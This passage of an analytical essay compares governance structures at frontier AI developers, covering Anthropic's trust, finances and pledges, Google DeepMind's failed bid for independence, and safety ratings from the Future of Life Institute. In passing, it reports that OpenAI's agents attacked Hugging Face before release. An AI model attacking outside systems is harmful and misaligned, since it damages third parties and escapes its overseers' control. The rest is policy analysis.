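At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would need about twelve years of revenue to cover $800 billion, before paying its staff or anyone else. It has therefore bet on growth. Suppose the bill came due over five years. If revenue grew by 10% a quarter from its third-quarter level, the company would take in about $1,060 billion over that time. At 5% a quarter it would take in only about $580 billion. (The growth rates and the five years are invented, and the company could also raise more money.)

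Anthropic has enough cash to get through a single three-month delay. But a policy of careful testing that slowed growth year after year could leave the company unable to pay for the computing it has ordered. Trustees who wanted to keep such a policy possible would have to examine computing contracts years before anyone proposed a particular release.

One financing deal makes short delays easier and long ones harder. Rijo describes an agreement under which the chip designer Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter. Anthropic needs less cash now, but $10 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $15.6 billion.

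Google has the right to tie some of its funding to revenue targets, which pressures Anthropic to meet them by a deadline. Anthropic redacted the targets in the published contract, so shareholders and the public can't tell whether delaying a release would make it miss one, though managers will know and the trustees can ask them.

These pressures support the argument that a developer must behave like a profit-maximiser to stay at the frontier, whatever its founders believe. The Pentagon dispute shows that this argument can be overstated, since Anthropic risked billions of dollars and kept growing. A company can afford some expensive refusals if the rest of its business is doing well, but it is much less likely to be able to afford one that stops the growth its contracts depend on.

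### What Anthropic tells investors and the public

On the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic reminds investors of its balancing duty. Mowshowitz's review of the filing has a section titled "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits". Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that it sounds as much as possible like a normal business.

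Warning shareholders that the company may forgo profit makes it harder for them to complain later that they weren't told, but it does not commit the company to doing so. The filing's other statements suggest limits on how much it would give up. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will on its own initiative let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. It also tells investors that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not succeed in using AI to build better AI.

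Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. It presents this as a business risk and does not promise to wait for the safety measures to catch up.

The Associated Press reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. At a valuation of around $1 trillion, that stock would be worth about $50 billion, which may be more than all the company's known restraint has cost it. But the pledge does not slow or limit any model, and the fund will be worth more if Anthropic grows faster.

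In the Public Benefit Report, Anthropic measures itself against five goals it chose. The first two are to solve the technical problems of AI safety and to make safety a universal practice backed by law. The others concern democracy, prosperity and sharing AI's benefits. The trust's commentary takes up about two pages at the end.

The trustees' comments are better evidence than the company's assessment of itself, because the trustees have no stock to protect. But they still depend heavily on managers for information, and their approval could mean either that they found little to criticise or that they had settled their disagreements in private. An account of what they advised on Mythos and the pause commitment, and of whether managers had intended to do something else, would be more useful for judging the structure than general approval or criticism.

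Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" Anthropic's progress towards its purpose "on faith", and by November 2026 many people in AI safety were no longer willing to do so.

### "Not a safe AI company"

*The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on November 18, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signatories criticize the company for racing to build self-improving AI and accuse it of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. They say it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for regulation that would benefit it, and they conclude that it "is not a safe AI company". More than a thousand people signed within a week.

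The organisers cite the February decision to drop the pause commitment, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The signatories include Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence is likely to be disastrous, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to develop faster. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company, also signed. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved but disagree about what it should do instead. Some of them also compete with Anthropic.

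The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledges is correct, since in February the company removed a promise to wait for its own safeguards whatever its rivals did. "Quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published the change with a long explanation. The company had already responded to the charge in that announcement, arguing that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe, and that publishing goals and risk reports would do more good than promises it might be unable to keep.

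The statement reveals no new decision in which Anthropic put profit ahead of safety, so it adds little evidence about the structure. It does suggest that the company is losing the trust of people who once vouched for it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bitter split with the safety movement that helped create the company. This could matter if Anthropic's restraint depends on its employees' convictions.

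### The founders' beliefs

Those convictions explain Anthropic's record better than its structure does. The founders held back the first Claude before the trust had elected anyone. Amodei led the refusal of the Pentagon's terms, and there is no sign that a guardian had to push him. When the founders came to believe that pausing unilaterally would do more harm than good, the company dropped its promise to pause, and neither the directors nor the trust stopped it. The share that gives the founders 50.1% of the general vote did not exist until the public offering, so it cannot explain any of these decisions.

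Explanations based on beliefs can be made to fit any decision. Anthropic's founders can be said to have feared an accident if the company waits, or to have thought a careful company should lead if it goes ahead. But some evidence of their beliefs does not depend on these decisions. The founders stood to gain enormously from the company's growth, yet Amodei has put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's report on the prospectus, and he and his co-founders set up a trust that could eventually outvote them.

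Anthropic's commercial interests also explain part of the record. A reputation for caution helps it sell to businesses and recruit researchers, and breaking its word to the public over surveillance could have hurt both sales and recruitment. But a company interested only in its reputation would have had good reason to keep the pause promise, at least until keeping it became expensive.

The structure may have helped in ways that leave little evidence. The founders may have found it easier to refuse the Pentagon because their investors had agreed to a public purpose from the start. Managers may also have limited the release of Mythos partly because they expected the trustees to ask about it. Both effects are plausible, but they would have supported what the founders already wanted to do. No known decision shows that the structure made them act differently.

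Anthropic's restraint could therefore change as its people change. Employees have become shareholders in a public company, and recruits who join for the stock may care less about the mission than those who came in 2021. Rijo reports that employees lose their voting shares if they leave for a competitor. Staff who moved to a rival in protest would then lose their say in disputes with the trust.

The trust's vote on risk reports offers the best chance of separating the structure's effect from the founders' influence. Suppose managers wanted to release a dangerous model because a rival was already selling a similar one, and the trustees refused to approve the report. If the trustees kept refusing while customers left for the rival, it would be the first known time Anthropic had lost business for safety without its founders choosing to.

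## Do AI developers without such structures behave differently?

If the founders' beliefs explain Anthropic's record better than its trust does, a developer with similar founders and no trust should behave much the same. Google DeepMind is close to being such a developer, because its founders asked Google for legal independence and did not get it.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London research company, in 2014 for $600 million, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind’s Autonomy Bid*. Google agreed to set up an ethics board, though DeepMind would not reveal who sat on it. DeepMind had no income at first, but Google later used its research in products, including the speech generator WaveNet and features for Android phones.

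DeepMind's founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. They suggested a partial spinout or a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021 after about two years. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. That board could hardly act as a mission guardian, since most of its members worked for the company they might have had to override.

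Alphabet had an obvious reason to refuse. It had paid for DeepMind's research for years, and a nonprofit structure might have kept the most valuable results out of its products. OpenAI's AGI clause was meant to limit Microsoft's use of OpenAI's research in the same way.

DeepMind has since moved closer to Google. In April 2023, after ChatGPT's success, Google merged it with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, moved to a new role as chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over day-to-day control and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some engineers feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

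Google's managers are well insulated from outside shareholders. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes through shares with ten votes each. If they wanted to test a finished model for three more months, no other shareholder could stop them, and Google's advertising profits would easily cover a lost $300 million contract. But no guardian could make them wait if they preferred to release it.

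### Holding back Gemini 4 Argon

On September 30, 2026, Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity experts and withheld it from the public for the time being so that hackers could not misuse it. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google also gave the US government early access and said it would collect testers' feedback before a wider release.

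Google had more reason than usual to hurry. Mills (2026) points out in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google had gone a long time without a new top-tier model before Argon. In August, according to Nolan, Google's best available model trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese developer. In the race experiment described earlier, the players who trailed were the ones who turned to unsafe development.

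Google had other reasons to be careful, though. Anthropic had already limited its Mythos model in the same way, so customers had seen the practice before. After forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, the US government had set up a voluntary process for vetting the most powerful AI models. The day before Google's announcement, Pichai and other executives signed an accord at the White House promising to police the risks of their own systems. Google may have limited Argon mainly because the government expected it to. If DeepMind had won its nonprofit structure in 2021, many observers would probably have credited that structure with the decision.

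Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on October 13, about two weeks after the first experts got the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, covers misuse and loss of control, with separate sections on outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation.

Delay alone is a poor measure of restraint. Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and had missed three release dates for it by August, but Nolan does not suggest that safety was the reason. If Google had been less open about its schedule, an outsider might have mistaken the delay for caution.

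### Founder control at Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of roughly $250 billion, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's twice-yearly assessment of AI developers. Neither Meta nor SpaceX has a mission guardian, and xAI had given up its public benefit status before the sale.

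Meta published a detailed safety report on Muse Spark, the model that the institute assessed. Meta concluded that the model posed a "high" chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and that safeguards reduced this to "moderate or lower", which is low enough for release under its rules. So a company with an ordinary charter looked for a danger, reported it and acted on it. But the institute's reviewers criticised Meta's safety framework because it doesn't disclose its thresholds or specify any power for the board over releases.

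xAI's report on Grok 4.1 is much thinner. It compares the model's abilities with those of other models but doesn't assign it a level of risk. The reviewers found no data on whether the model could automate AI research, and no procedure for deciding about a release when a model crosses one of xAI's thresholds. They also cited reports that people had used Grok to create sexual images of children on a large scale.

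Zuckerberg and Musk are both very hard for shareholders to overrule, but their companies treat safety differently. Meta's approach to safety has also changed under the same corporate structure. The Future of Life Institute moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth in 2026, and its reviewers noticed that the company took the dangers of advanced AI more seriously after a change of leadership. Founder control seems to make a company's conduct depend on the views of the founder and the people the founder appoints, which fits the evidence from older companies with dual-class shares.

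### A company with nothing to sell

Safe Superintelligence tried to escape commercial pressure by having no product. Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI scientist who had voted to dismiss Altman, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They announced that they would build a safe superintelligence and sell nothing until it was finished.

The plan removes much of the cost of waiting. A company with no customers has no $300 million contract to lose and no quarterly sales target to miss. Its managers also have no reason to inflate current earnings, as managers in Stein's model are tempted to do.

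Safe Superintelligence had no sales, so it depended entirely on investors, who had put in about $3 billion by April 2025. They could refuse to invest more if a rival seemed to be winning. Rivals could also hire its staff, and Gross left for Meta within about a year of founding the company. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said the company might release something earlier than planned, partly because the public would benefit from seeing powerful AI before it was finished. The company has no mission guardian to hold him to the original plan, though a guardian might not have objected, since one of his reasons was the public's interest.

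### Five developers on the same points

A comparison is fairest where the developers faced similar choices. The safety reports and outside testers in the table below are for the models that the Future of Life Institute assessed, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The last column includes later events.

| Developer | Who has most control | Safety report | Outside testers before release | Model delayed or limited for safety |
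| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The founders and the trust | Detailed (Claude Opus 4.7) | One government institute | Mythos |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's board | Detailed (GPT-5.5) | Two government institutes and several private groups | Astra, and two unnamed models |
| Google | Page and Brin | Less detailed (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Three private groups | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Detailed (Muse Spark) | Eight private groups | No well-documented case |
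| xAI | Musk | Brief (Grok 4.1) | None named | No well-documented case |

The developers with mission guardians do well on all three points, but Google does nearly as well, and Meta matches them on two. Of the three, outside testing is the least closely related to corporate structure. Anthropic named only one outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, and reviewers criticised its "minimal external footprint". Meta named eight groups, some of which helped design tests as well as run them.

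The number of testers is a weak indicator of their independence. One of Meta's eight testers was Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. A government institute that takes no money from a developer may test more rigorously than several paid contractors. Anthropic reviews what its testers want to publish and may redact it, whereas OpenAI lets its testers publish without approval once the model is released.

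The longest continuous access any outside group had to GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro before release was between two and three weeks, far short of the three months in the running example. OpenAI also told the institute that outsiders finished their tests only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. The attack on Hugging Face that summer showed how much harm a model can do before release.

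All nine companies in the index have gaps in their safety testing. None hired independent experts to check its own tests for dangerous abilities. None ran a controlled trial of whether its latest model helps people cause harm, although Anthropic had run one for an earlier model.

The law also makes it harder to treat a safety report as a sign of good governance, because a developer may publish a good report either out of its directors' concern for the public or to avoid a penalty. California requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by the time they release a new frontier model, and to say how much outsiders were involved. New York and Illinois have similar laws, and from 2028 Illinois will also require a yearly audit by an outside firm.

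Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Their structures are too different to have caused the same change, but all four face competition. Reviewers noticed that the developers excuse themselves from applying their rules strictly when competitors don't follow similar ones.

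The companies' leaders have also taken similar positions on a joint pause. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or stopping development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on rivals stopping at the same time. If a mission guardian made a developer more willing to stop alone, these positions should differ.

Between 2024 and 2026 the same four companies also reversed their earlier bans on military uses of their AI. They were not equally willing to compromise, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, but even Anthropic had moved far from a general ban.

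### What independent raters found

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades on the American college scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

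The table gives the results for the five developers discussed above. The last column leaves out the governance area. It is a rough calculation from the published letter grades, so it differs slightly from the institute's more precise scores.

| Developer | Overall grade | Overall score | Governance grade | Rough score without governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B | 2.5 |
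| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | 2.1 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C− | 2.0 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | 1.0 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | 0.5 |

The two developers with mission guardians received the highest grades, but this match between grades and structure is partly circular because structure is itself one of the indicators in the governance area. The institute says it includes structure because ordinary companies may have a legal duty to put shareholders' returns first. The law leaves directors much more freedom than that, as the business judgment rule shows.

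Without the governance grades, the companies rank in the same order, but OpenAI barely leads Google. Google's overall score is 1.36 points above xAI's, though both are conventional companies, while Anthropic's is only 0.65 above Google's. Something other than a mission guardian must therefore explain the gap between Google and xAI, and it affects these grades more than whatever separates Anthropic from Google.

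The other four companies in the index are ordinary for-profits, and all scored below 0.9. They are Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France. Including them would make unusual structures look better, but the comparison would be poor. Chinese developers make fewer voluntary promises partly because they answer to regulators in other ways, and DeepSeek was not among the ten most capable developers when the institute chose its sample.

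Raters also reward disclosure. Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a full whistleblowing policy. When the institute compared the companies' policies, using both public and private information, Anthropic averaged 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. On whistleblowing, then, the companies with unusual structures were more open but did not protect staff better. Companies can also gain credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is shown to be safe. xAI did not return the survey in 2026, which may explain some of its fall.

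Another rating shows a similar pattern. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored how well companies' published frameworks provide for risk governance. Anthropic got 49% and OpenAI 35%, compared with 25% for Microsoft and 21% for Amazon, two conventional companies with long-established boards and audit departments. The paper suggests that frontier AI may need different practices from ordinary corporate governance, or that these companies had not written their existing practices into their frameworks. It also notes that developers of less capable models may face less pressure to explain themselves.

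Those scores cover what companies wrote and don't show what happened when a valuable model was ready for release. The two ratings also aren't fully independent, because both assess how frameworks provide for governance and risk treatment. The institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings.

### Why the comparison can't settle the cause

With only five developers, the pattern could be due to chance. If structure had no effect on the scores, the two developers with mission guardians would still take the top two places one time in ten. The index also covers only a short period, which ended before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Google limited Argon and Anthropic went public.

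The founders also chose their own structures, so their caution could explain both why they set up a trust and why they test thoroughly. No government has imposed mission guardians on AI developers the way Massachusetts imposed staggered boards on companies.

DeepMind's case partly solves this problem. Its founders wanted a mission-based structure but Alphabet refused, so DeepMind had no guardian even though its founders had similar concerns to Anthropic's. If guardians made most of the difference, DeepMind should score about the same as Meta, since Alphabet and Meta are both listed companies controlled by their founders. But its score is much closer to OpenAI's. This suggests that the beliefs of founders and researchers explain a good part of the ratings, though Google also has an older reputation to protect than most developers and more money to protect it with.

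A developer's behaviour may also depend on who chooses to work there. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risks have reason to prefer a company that promises to take those risks seriously, and their presence may make it more careful whatever its charter requires. But researchers also move for other reasons. In one week of June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the Gemini project, to OpenAI, and John Jumper, a co-inventor of the protein-modelling system AlphaFold, to Anthropic. Engineers told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered large sums, because Google had fallen behind in coding, and because they wanted shares in companies about to go public. Recruits who come for such reasons could make a developer with a mission guardian less cautious.

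A statistical study could allow for some of these differences, but none relating developers' governance to their safety practice seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Lévesque's comparison of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is a set of case studies. A useful study would need many more developers, or a record of many decisions at each one, including what managers first proposed and who changed their minds. Companies keep most of that record private.

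Changes within a single company may be more informative for now. Hassabis gave up daily control of DeepMind in August 2026, while Page and Brin kept their votes. If Google's testing becomes less thorough over the next few years, the change in leadership will be a more likely cause than the ownership structure. Argon's limited release came less than two months after Hassabis stepped back, too soon to show whether DeepMind's caution depended on him.
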